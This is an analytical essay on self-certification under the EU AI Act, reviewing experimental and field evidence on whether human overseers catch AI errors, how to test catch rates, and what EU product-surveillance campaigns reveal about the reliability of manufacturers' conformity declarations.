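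Buscemi and colleagues tried the list on a real project at the Swedish truck maker Scania, an AI system that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. For robustness, they cited trials with heavy simulated traffic and artificial attacks. For manual override, they recorded that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and correct its labels "during development". Article 14 covers oversight while the system is in use, so this entry is little evidence of oversight once a truck is on the road. They also recorded that safety and security engineers verify the system's outputs before these are used in final decisions, but gave no figure for how many false alarms or missed attacks the engineers notice.

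The list is meant as a reference that others can extend, and it explicitly allows for different ways of breaking down the requirements, so it would be unfair to fault it for not being a test protocol. An assessor could turn the item on whether operators are able to supervise the system into a proper experiment. But the ranking company could tick all seven boxes using the file described above without ever finding out whether recruiters catch errors.

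### A self-certification carried out in the open

Companies rarely publish their internal checks, so this example comes from researchers. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a system that recognises emotions from facial expressions. It was part of an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's reactions. The original software was no longer in active development, so they rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

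They based their assessment on the AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They examined only reliability and fairness, so they did not assess autonomy and control, the dimension closest to human oversight. They said they left out other dimensions that carried a comparable risk because they lacked time.

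The first version chose the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Further testing showed that its confidence was extremely low, averaging about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, was 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.39 for four options. The existing documentation included accuracy but nothing about this uncertainty. The second check in Annex VI consists of examining documentation, so a reviewer can find only the problems that someone has thought to measure.

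The exercise also supports the argument that having to check makes products better. Autischer and colleagues added training images, labelled them by age, gender and race, and built a larger model. The results improved on every measure they compared:

| Measure | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The minimum accuracy was 60%, so the new version passed on reliability. It also passed on fairness, although its accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. Autischer and colleagues disclosed this gap and explained that they could not find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would have to be fixed before the system was certified for other uses.

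That is a reasonable decision for an art installation, but it shows how much of the assessment a self-assessor can settle by describing the intended use. The ranking company could likewise declare that its software is for graduate recruitment. Poor rankings of applicants over 50 would then look like a minor limitation, even if some customers also use the tool to hire experienced staff.

Autischer and colleagues do not claim that their system complies with the Act. The harmonised standards did not exist, and the Fraunhofer catalogue cannot replace them or the legal procedure. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and post-market monitoring, so the exercise did not fully cover two of the three checks in Annex VI. They add that certifying one's own system is inherently different from having an independent third party do it. The law currently requires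 such a third party, called a notified body, for this system because emotion recognition counts as a biometric use.

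## Whether overseers catch errors, and what it takes to show it

The managing director of the CV-ranking company could sign the declaration in good faith and still be wrong. Testers caught 80% of the planted errors in the company's trial, but it is hard to tell from that what recruiters will do on an ordinary working day when the software ranks an applicant wrongly. The overseers' own impressions are also a poor guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks, cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI programmer. They missed defects that gave no outward sign because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault, yet they were confident.

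In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the functions these policies expect of them. Later research mostly supports this, with some exceptions that affect how a provider should test oversight.

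### People working with flawed advice

In 2023, the Commission's JRC ran an experiment on this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had completed a short task beforehand, such as adding up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

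About a third of the professionals decided without AI help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite that warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women.

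However, the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, rather than automation bias. But they overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so its bias still affected the results.

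Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, observed much closer adherence. They gave 528 people in the United States, recruited online, four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), all four equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The AI's recommendations were simulated, so the researchers could control how biased they were. For high-status jobs, the share of choices that favoured white candidates changed as follows:

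| AI recommendations | Share of choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| White candidates about 74% of the time | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

The recommendations also influenced people who called them poor. But going along with the AI was easy in this experiment because the candidates it recommended were as good as the others. A recruiter who finds an obviously weak applicant at the top of a list might react differently. However, Wilson and colleagues had discarded the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, so their results come from the more attentive decisions.

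Neither paper reports what share of the AI's errors people caught. The JRC's researchers knew how well each applicant had really done, but they analysed whom the professionals favoured and how far they followed the AI. Wilson and colleagues made the four main candidates equally qualified, so there was no right choice among them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did measure this by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had put the errors in themselves. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

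These were the same people using the same screen. The ranking company may be able to report a catch rate of about 80% if it plants typing errors in its trial, but it may get less than half of that if it plants errors of judgement, which are probably the ones that harm applicants.

Expertise helps overseers catch errors, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with a rating suggested for each by a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The figures don't predict accuracy in practice, because most hospitals probably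 wouldn't buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time, but they are strong evidence that automation bias affects experts too.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, an AI recommends 100 candidates. Recruiters can use or skip the list and then search the CV database themselves. Kaya and Bogers compared women's chances of selection with men's, so that 1 means equal chances:

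| Who selected the candidates | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top candidates) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters, from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters, from the list and their own search afterwards | 0.85 |

The recruiters therefore removed part of the AI's bias, and did best when they used the list and then kept looking. This was not a randomised experiment, because recruiters decided when to use the AI, often according to how difficult the job seemed. The groups of jobs may therefore have differed in other ways. Recruiters could also give candidates equal chances and still choose the wrong ones, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired. Still, its recruiters worked under better conditions than Wilson's participants. The search results hid names, photos and gender, and recruiters viewed more than 100 CVs per job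 on average.

### When oversight makes accuracy worse

An overseer who catches errors may also overturn outputs that were correct. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the overseer's catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. After oversight,

final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e*(1 − *h*) is the errors the overseer misses, and (1 − *e*)*f* is the errors the overseer adds. The formula assumes, in the overseers' favor, that they replace every wrong output they reject with the right one.

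Suppose the ranking software misjudges 5% of applicants, and recruiters catch 40% of those errors but wrongly overturn 3% of the correct judgements. Out of 10,000 applicants, the software gets 500 wrong. The recruiters correct 200 of these and miss 300. They also overturn 285 of the 9,500 correct judgements. That leaves 585 errors, or 5.85%, so the company's customers would have had more accurate results without oversight.

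Although 3% sounds much smaller than 40%, it applies to a far larger number of cases. Oversight improves accuracy only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. At an error rate of 5%, an overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. The bar rises as the system improves:

| System's error rate | How many times likelier the overseer must be to overturn a wrong output | Catch rate needed if *f* = 3% |
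|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12% |
| 10% | 9 | 27% |
| 5% | 19 | 57% |
| 2% | 49 | Impossible |

In the bottom row, even an overseer who caught every error would add more than they removed.

Evidence from American courts suggests this can happen in practice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide on bail with an algorithm's help. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A company whose trial happens to include a few overseers this good could easily overrate its product.

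Oversight can still be worthwhile when it lowers accuracy, because some errors do more harm than others. In the example, recruiters remove 200 errors and add 285, so total harm falls if the removed errors would have done at least 1.43 times as much harm on average as the added ones. That could well happen if the recruiters mostly rescue strong applicants whom the software had rejected, and their own errors mostly consist of adding weak applicants to the interview list, which wastes an hour each. Total harm would not fall if they mostly overruled the software to reject people they found unfamiliar, as the JRC's results suggest some would.

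An overseer may also be valuable on the rare occasions when the whole system fails, for instance if an update ranks everyone with a foreign degree last. An average error rate measured in normal operation doesn't capture this benefit.

### Override rates in the field

Organisations rarely know *h* or *f*, but many know how often their staff depart from a recommendation. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate a domestic violence victim's risk of further abuse. Officers can overrule its score but accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials interviewed for The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess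 risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes from the 95% figure that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

That conclusion may be right, but the 95% alone does not establish it. The override rate is *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, and very different situations produce the same 5%:

| System's error rate | Catch rate | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
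| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 0% | 5.3% | 5% | 10% |

The top row describes perfect oversight of a good system. In the bottom row, officers overturn only correct scores, which doubles the number of errors.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which scores were wrong. The New York Times reports that 14% of the women whom VioGén rated as low risk later reported being harmed again. Some of those scores may have been reasonable, because low risk doesn't mean no risk. In a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. These alarming figures don't show how well the officers oversaw the system. To judge that, an investigator would have to check each file for information the officer had that justified a higher score. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025,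 according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

Frequent overrides are no better as evidence that overseers catch errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Their override rate was six times that of the Spanish police, but Angelova and colleagues' results show that this may be weak evidence of greater vigilance.

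Override rates also depend on factors unrelated to errors. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) reports that caseworkers shift their overrides towards a programme when places in it have just opened up. Fear of blame may also matter. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that judges have less to fear from a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it. A recruiter might similarly find it safer to accept a ranking than to explain to a manager why they changed it.

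### How many errors a test needs

To measure how often overseers catch errors, a provider has to give them errors it already knows about. Suppose the ranking company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that recruiters miss fewer than 5% of errors. If they really missed 5%, the probability of catching *n* errors in a row would be 0.95^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59, where it is 4.8%. So the recruiters must catch all of 59 planted errors. If they miss one, the company needs 93 planted errors in total, with the other 92 caught, to make the same claim.

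Going by the experiments above, most companies would fail this test. Showing only that recruiters catch more than half of the errors would be much cheaper. The company could plant 20 errors and require recruiters to find at least 15. Recruiters who catch 80% of errors on average would pass about four times out of five. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not measuring the catch rate at all, though a reasonable one for not proving that oversight is nearly perfect.

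The test also needs correct outputs, or an overseer could get full marks by rejecting everything. Showing that recruiters overturn fewer than 3% of correct judgements takes 99 correct cases with none overturned.

Waiting for errors to turn up on their own takes much longer. If the software misjudges 2% of applicants, recruiters have to review about 2,950 ordinary applications to encounter 59 errors. At the three minutes per application that the company recommends, that is about 148 hours, or just over four weeks of work for one recruiter. Someone else then has to examine all 2,950 applications to find the software's errors. Even then, nobody will learn how well the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

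Planted errors avoid this problem, but they have to resemble the system's real errors, which the provider may not know. They also make errors look common. In the part of Beck and colleagues' experiment that counted toward the results, four of the seven figures were wrong, and people who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert. In their data, it made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but three cases are very few compared with a month in which nearly everything is correct.

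The dispute over what counts as an unfair output also affects which errors to plant. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the overseer of a hiring system would not have to follow the provider's statistical measure of fairness and should consider EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and judges' intuition. A provider can avoid the problem by planting only clear-cut errors, but then the catch rate measures only how often overseers catch errors of that kind.

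### From the provider's trial to the deployer's office

Suppose the company has done everything well. In its trial, recruiters caught 80% of realistic errors and wrongly overturned 3% of correct judgements, so oversight reduced the error rate from 5% to 3.85%. A customer then buys the software, and its busier recruiters catch only 40% of errors. If nothing else changes, the customer's error rate is 5.85%, which is higher than it would be without oversight, although the software and the declaration are the same.

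Lack of time is the most obvious reason the catch rate might fall. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. At Jobindex, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this could explain why the results varied in fairness from month to month. Testers in a provider's trial, by contrast, usually have no other work waiting, and they know someone is checking their answers.

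How often overseers catch errors also depends on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants identified something themselves, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. The rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. A provider that tests its product on its own engineers may overlook a similar difference between them and its users. The size of automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

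Overseers' behaviour also changes over time, in ways that a trial lasting an afternoon would miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. At Jobindex, the results of recruiters who used the AI became fairer over 27 months, possibly because the recruiters were learning where its list was weak.

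The provider's trial is still useful, because a bad result probably carries over to the workplace more reliably than a good one. Overseers who miss most errors when they are rested, trained and aware that they are being tested are unlikely to do better at the end of a long shift.

### What might raise the catch rate

The best-supported change to the interface is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But a recruiter who has to judge 400 applications before seeing the ranking gains almost nothing from it. The company could instead hide the score on every tenth application, which would keep recruiters in practice and produce some independent judgements to compare with the software's.

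Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but they can also increase it. If the ranking tool's explanation for a lowered score is that the applicant has no driving licence, a recruiter can check the CV. An explanation such as "weak match with successful employees" gives the recruiter nothing to check, but might still make the score more convincing.

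The evidence that awareness training works is weak. The JRC's participants followed a biased AI despite a clear warning, although the experiment had no group that used the same AI without the warning. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when Wilson's participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, and suggests that companies could include such tests in training. But in Wilson's paper, none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant. A provider shouldn't assume that a similar test would make its customers' recruiters noticeably fairer.

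Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, but it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might do more. Effort did affect their decisions. When rejecting a figure meant the extra work of typing in the correct one, participants rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The ranking company's rule that recruiters must justify every change in writing could have both effects. Whether the rule helps depends on how common errors are and how much harm they cause.

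People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors in the same experiment, but they also overturned more correct figures. An employer could take scepticism into account when choosing overseers, though with a very accurate system the wrongly overturned figures could easily cancel out the benefit.

These studies offer little direct evidence for any particular workload limit, though limits seem sensible. Beck and colleagues found that participants who took longer missed fewer errors, after adjustment for other factors, but also overturned more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may already have been more careful. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so they could not compare time limits. To set a limit such as fifty cases a day, a provider would have to test the same kind of overseer at several workloads, which it could do in the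 trial that measures the catch rate.

### Proposals for testing oversight

In a policy brief for ZEW, a German economic research institute, Walter (2023) proposed testing human oversight while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. Walter argued that nobody should rely on oversight if tests showed that it failed to prevent harm or made harm worse. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for making such tests compulsory. Lawmakers did not adopt the idea, and the draft standard's short clause on testing for automation bias may be the nearest equivalent.

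Guidance published since then is often a list of questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), for example, asks whether more than one person oversees each case, whether overseers can adjust rankings, and whether they know about the risks of automation bias. These questions are useful to a design team, but as with the checklist from Luxembourg and Sweden, the ranking company could answer them all without planting an error to see whether overseers catch it.

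*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework that could help prepare for a real test. Its hiring example is a system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100, and it defines the main risk as judging applicants less suitable than they are. Having this definition in writing would make it harder for a provider to count only the errors that recruiters are good at spotting, such as weak applicants placed near the top of the list.

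Somebody still has to set the pass mark for effective oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough", and that the effectiveness of oversight depends on technical, individual and contextual factors. The error formula does provide a minimum. If oversight leaves people worse off than the system alone would, even after giving extra weight to the most harmful errors, it is hard to see how it could count as effective. To apply this minimum, a provider has to report *e*, *h* and *f* together, rather than a catch rate alone.

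The JRC's longer report on its experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends that organisations look beyond the individual reviewer and monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. It also recommends that they explain to staff when to override the system and give them data on their own performance and biases. Professionals who took part had asked for this kind of help, saying they lacked guidance on when to override and rarely found out whether a decision had been right.

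A provider could build some of this feedback into its product. The ranking software could occasionally insert a fictitious application with a known error, tell the recruiter afterwards whether they caught it, and remove the application before anyone sends out invitations. An employer whose recruiters reviewed two of these applications a week in total would have 59 results in about seven months, from its own staff under their usual workload. The provider could then compare those results with its original trial if its customers agreed to share them.

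## What tests of CE-marked products have found

Inspectors have tested CE-marked products other than AI systems for many years. They rarely test random samples, which would directly show how reliable manufacturers' declarations are. Products such as camping cookers also differ from AI systems such as hiring tools in several ways that matter for this comparison.

### The joint campaigns

Joint Actions on Compliance of Products (JACOP) is an EU-funded programme in which national market surveillance authorities test products together. The authorities agree on a test plan, buy samples in shops and online, and send them to accredited laboratories. They also check warnings, markings and instructions. The 2024 campaign involved 65 authorities from 28 countries and covered 16 product categories. *JACOP 2024 Final Rapport de projet* reports that 268 of the 407 products tested, or 66%, failed at least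 one requirement.

A product failed overall if it had even one fault, whether that was an unstable swing or a manual in the wrong language. Of the products checked for warnings, markings or instructions, 49% failed, as did 54% of those given a technical test. The technical failure rate is more relevant to whether human oversight works.

Results varied widely between product categories. In the technical tests, 74 of 89 swings and climbing toys failed, as did 48 of 58 LED tubes. All 17 electric motors met the efficiency requirements, but 15 lacked required product information. Of 18 refrigerators, 17 passed, and the laboratory could not complete its tests on the other. The European Commission's *Air conditioner tests show good results, and some concerns* (2025) reports that all 14 air conditioners met the efficiency requirements, but three had incomplete or inaccurate information sheets. The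 authorities noted that the rules had applied for more than ten years and suggested making them stricter.

The 2025 campaign covered 11 types of product. The Commission has published these results for three of them:

| Product | Who assesses it before sale | Tested | Failed overall | Failed laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled and other radio toys | Manufacturer, if it applies harmonised standards | 88 | 71 (81%) | 53 (60%) |
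| Small electronic products | Manufacturer | 173 | 91 (53%) | About half |
| Gas barbecues, stoves and camping cookers | Notified body | 74 | 54 (73%) | 31 (42%) |

The toys' main fault was interference, often because they transmitted outside their permitted frequencies. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) explains that such interference can disrupt navigation and safety communications. The electronic products, which cost €10 on average, often had too much lead in their solder or banned plasticisers in their cables, according to the European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*.

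The gas appliances cost more, at €170 on average. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) attributes 23 of the 54 failures to missing documents or markings and the rest to performance problems, such as camping cookers that were unsafe at high temperatures. The authorities classed 37 of the failures as low risk and five as high or serious risk, and had not finished assessing some of the others.

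A separate EU programme focuses on consumer safety. The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report* includes its results for three kinds of product that carry the CE marking. Laboratory tests found faults in 42 of 87 lighting chains, 43 of 80 mini electric heaters and 47 of 180 slime toys.

The authorities had run the same tests on slime toys in 2019, when 39 of 195 samples (20%) released too much boron. Five years later, 46 of 180 (26%) did. The failure rate fell from 15% to 2% for dry and pliable slimes but rose from 22% to 37% for liquid and sticky ones. The two sets of samples may have differed in other ways, but some manufacturers evidently still did not check properly, even though the problem was well publicised and the limit was clear.

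### How much the sampling inflates the failure rates

The JACOP authorities warn that their results do not represent the European market, because they generally choose products according to risk. In an earlier campaign covering 756 products, they drew up checklists for finding the products most likely to fail, according to PROSAFE's *Layman's Report* (2019). Targeting helps inspectors with a limited budget get dangerous goods off the shelves, but it also means that an ordinary product is less likely to be faulty than the campaign results suggest.

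The size of the distortion depends on how good the inspectors are at spotting bad products. Let *p* be the true failure rate on the market, and suppose inspectors are *k* times as likely to pick a given non-compliant product as a given compliant one. Then

failure rate in the sample = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

The 66% from the 2024 campaign is compatible with very different markets:

| How many times likelier inspectors are to pick a non-compliant product | True failure rate |
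|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 66% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 19% |

*Product Safety Baseline Compliance Research* (2023), by the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards, is the closest thing to a test of ordinary products. The regulator bought popular products, half online and half in shops, and reported results for 700 products in 14 categories. Of these, 340 (49%) failed at least one requirement, but only 81 (12%) had a fault that could cause harm. For example, 20 of 50 models of Bluetooth headphones failed, all because of labelling. Of 50 models of children's scooters, 32 failed, and some had a steering tube that could injure small fingers.

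The regulator warns against using these results to estimate compliance across the country. Its buyers looked for bestsellers, which probably comply more often than obscure products, and some of the goods, such as scented candles and cushions, carry no CE marking. Still, most people have bestsellers at home, so the figures may describe a typical purchase better than a random sample of all models would.

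The regulator also runs a programme in which local authorities choose products according to risk. In 2021–22, when the regulator was buying the popular products, 457 of 598 products in this programme (76%) failed, according to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme*. If the 49% for popular products were the true market rate, local authorities would have been about 3.4 times as likely to pick any given non-compliant product as any given compliant one. Applying the same factor to the JACOP result of 66% gives a true failure rate of about 36%. This estimate is very rough, because the UK programmes tested different kinds of goods, but it is probably more realistic than 66%.

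With a failure rate of 36%, the declarations would be 64% reliable. If only faults that could cause harm count, reliability would be about 88%, based on the results for popular products in the UK. A hospital or employer might reasonably care more about the second figure, but the first is closer to what a manufacturer declares, which is that its product meets all the requirements.

### Did products assessed by outsiders do better?

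The 2024 campaign included goods that manufacturers can assess alone and goods that need a notified body. Makers of LED tubes, refrigerators, air conditioners, boilers and motors can declare conformity themselves. So can toy makers that apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. A notified body must take part for dental implants, dermal fillers, civil explosives and the weighing instruments that shops use to charge customers. The technical results were:

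| Product | Who assesses it before sale | Failed technical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swings and climbing toys | Manufacturer, if it applies harmonised standards | 74 of 89 |
| LED tubes | Manufacturer | 48 of 58 |
| Solid-fuel boilers | Manufacturer | 9 of 10 |
| Shop refrigerators and freezers | Manufacturer | 6 of 12 |
| Household refrigerators | Manufacturer | 1 of 18 |
| Air conditioners | Manufacturer | 1 of 14 |
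| Electric motors | Manufacturer | 0 of 17 |
| Weighing instruments | Notified body | 15 of 16 |
| Detonators and other explosives | Notified body | 8 of 23 |
| Dermal fillers | Notified body | 4 of 17 |
| Dental implants | Notified body | 0 of 7 |

The table omits electrical cables because separate fire-performance rules can require an outside assessor for some of them. It also omits child car seats, lifeboats and gas containers, which carry other approval marks instead of the CE marking.

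Overall, 64% of the products that manufacturers could assess alone failed, compared with 43% of those that needed a notified body. This gap depends on a few product categories. Excluding climbing toys and LED tubes from the first group and weighing instruments from the second lowers the failure rates to 24% and 26%, respectively. In these data, the failure rate therefore depends more on which products were tested than on who assessed them.

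The laboratories also tested for very different things. A refrigerator fails if it uses too much electricity, and an implant fails if it isn't sterile. "Failed" is a little strong for some of the dermal fillers. The European Commission's *Dermal fillers tested in EU market surveillance campaign* (2026) reports that one of the four was toxic to cells in a laboratory test and another exceeded a limit on bacterial toxins, but the other two contained compounds that nobody had identified yet.

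Lawmakers also require notified bodies mainly for dangerous products, which may be harder to make well. That would make outside assessment look worse than it is. But companies that sell implants to dentists may be more careful than companies that sell toys online, which would make outside assessment look better than it is. The campaign data can't separate these effects.

Some products that need an outside assessment may never have had one. More than two-fifths of the gas appliances in the 2025 campaign had performance faults, even though the law requires a notified body to assess them. Perhaps the notified body missed the faults, the manufacturer changed the product after approval, or the seller skipped the assessment. It is also unclear why so many weighing instruments failed. The European Commission's *EU tests reveal problems with non-automatic weighing instruments sold online* (2026)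 reports that 13 of 14 failed, mostly because electromagnetic fields disturbed them. The final report counts 15 failures out of 16, apparently because it includes two more instruments that lacked a compulsory measurement mark, and it is doubtful that a notified body ever approved those two.

Australian and New Zealand regulators tested household electrical equipment in their highest risk class, which suppliers must have certified and registered before sale. *2019 2020 Check Testing Report* (Atkins, 2022) reports that 11 of 22 LED lamps failed. Four of the 11 were registered. The suppliers of the other seven had bypassed the system, so those failures are not evidence about the quality of certification.

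Child car seats need approval from a public authority, based on crash tests, before they go on sale. Yet seven of nine seats failed crash tests in the 2024 campaign, according to the European Commission's *EU testing of child car seats reveals multiple failures* (2026). Some seats had headrests that broke, and others did not protect the child's head, neck or chest well enough. The approval tests use samples of a model, and seats made later may be weaker. The authorities advised importers to monitor quality and have seats retested independently if possible.

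### The testing industry's own studies

A better comparison would test the same kind of product with and without outside certification. The testing industry has come closest to doing this, but its members sell the certification, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

In 2022, the TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, had its members buy 120 electrical products in seven EU countries, including battery chargers, irons, hairdryers and space heaters. All had the CE marking and none had a mark from an outside certifier. A laboratory found that 85 of them (71%) failed safety requirements and 28 (23%) were dangerous enough to cause injury or damage property. In the previous round, published in 2017, 17% were dangerous.

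Wennersten (2023), who bought some of the products and works for the testing company Intertek, concludes that the EU market is "still full of" non-compliant products that manufacturers had declared compliant. Nemko, another testing company, reports in *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) that the laboratory had no ties to the TIC Council and that the members picked well-known and unknown brands at random from shop shelves. Using an independent laboratory makes biased measurements less likely, but the selection was less rigorous than "random" suggests. Wennersten describes buying 20 products from four shops in northern Stockholm.

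The result is more worrying because the products came from ordinary shops rather than anonymous online sellers. But the study excluded products with a certifier's mark, which left out manufacturers that had voluntarily paid for certification and are probably more careful than average. The 71% therefore overstates the failure rate among all products that could lawfully be sold on the manufacturer's self-assessment alone.

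An earlier round of tests, from 2014 to 2016, also included certified products. Telles and Taidi (2018) report in *IFIA comments on the "Draft Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies"* that 17% of self-declared small household appliances had safety-critical failures, compared with less than 1% of certified ones. They were writing on behalf of a testing industry federation, urging a US agency to make more use of private certifiers.

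Most of the self-declared appliances came from Europe and most of the certified ones from the United States, so the two groups differed in brands, shops and law enforcement. Careful manufacturers may also be more willing to pay for certification. These differences could explain much of the gap, though their effects would have to be very large to explain all of it. A convincing study would compare both kinds of product bought in the same shops at similar prices, and would be run by an organisation that doesn't sell certification.

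When the European Commission asked OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, to accept manufacturers' declarations for electrical equipment, OSHA looked for better evidence. It refused the request and explained why in the Federal Register's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). Commenters had agreed that there were no data in the US or Europe that could accurately distinguish the safety of certified equipment from that of uncertified equipment.

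OSHA compared injuries from electrical equipment in the US and Europe. In 2005, about 0.46 in every 100,000 private-sector workers in the US were injured badly enough to miss three or more days of work. The nearest European figure was 0.87. OSHA acknowledged that the two sets of statistics used different definitions and methods. European mains voltage is also roughly twice as high as American, so the same fault could do more harm.

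OSHA also cited an EU test of portable lamps in which 162 of 226 failed technical requirements. Several commenters objected that the authorities had not chosen the lamps at random. OSHA replied that this didn't matter because the test showed that self-declaration had let many faulty products reach the market. That is a fair answer for a regulator deciding whether to require checks before sale, but estimating how likely a particular lamp is to be faulty still requires a representative sample.

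The notice includes figures from the certifier Underwriters Laboratories (UL) on products that manufacturers had submitted for certification, so the figures include faults found before sale. On first testing, 16% of information technology equipment, 31% of appliances and 45% of lighting products failed. UL estimated that at least 20% of all the products it received would have gone on sale with faults without its review.

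UL earns money from these reviews and, as OSHA noted, did not explain its method. A manufacturer that expects UL to find its mistakes may also check less carefully than one that declares conformity on its own. But most manufacturers presumably submit products they believe are ready, so the figures suggest that many honest companies miss faults in their own work.

### From toys and cookers to AI systems

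Many of the worst results involve cheap goods whose sellers are hard to trace. In the 2024 campaign, 77% of products bought online failed, compared with 61% of those bought in shops. The gap was wider for the electronic products tested in 2025, where 49 of 69 bought online contained too much of a restricted substance, compared with 37 of 104 bought in shops.

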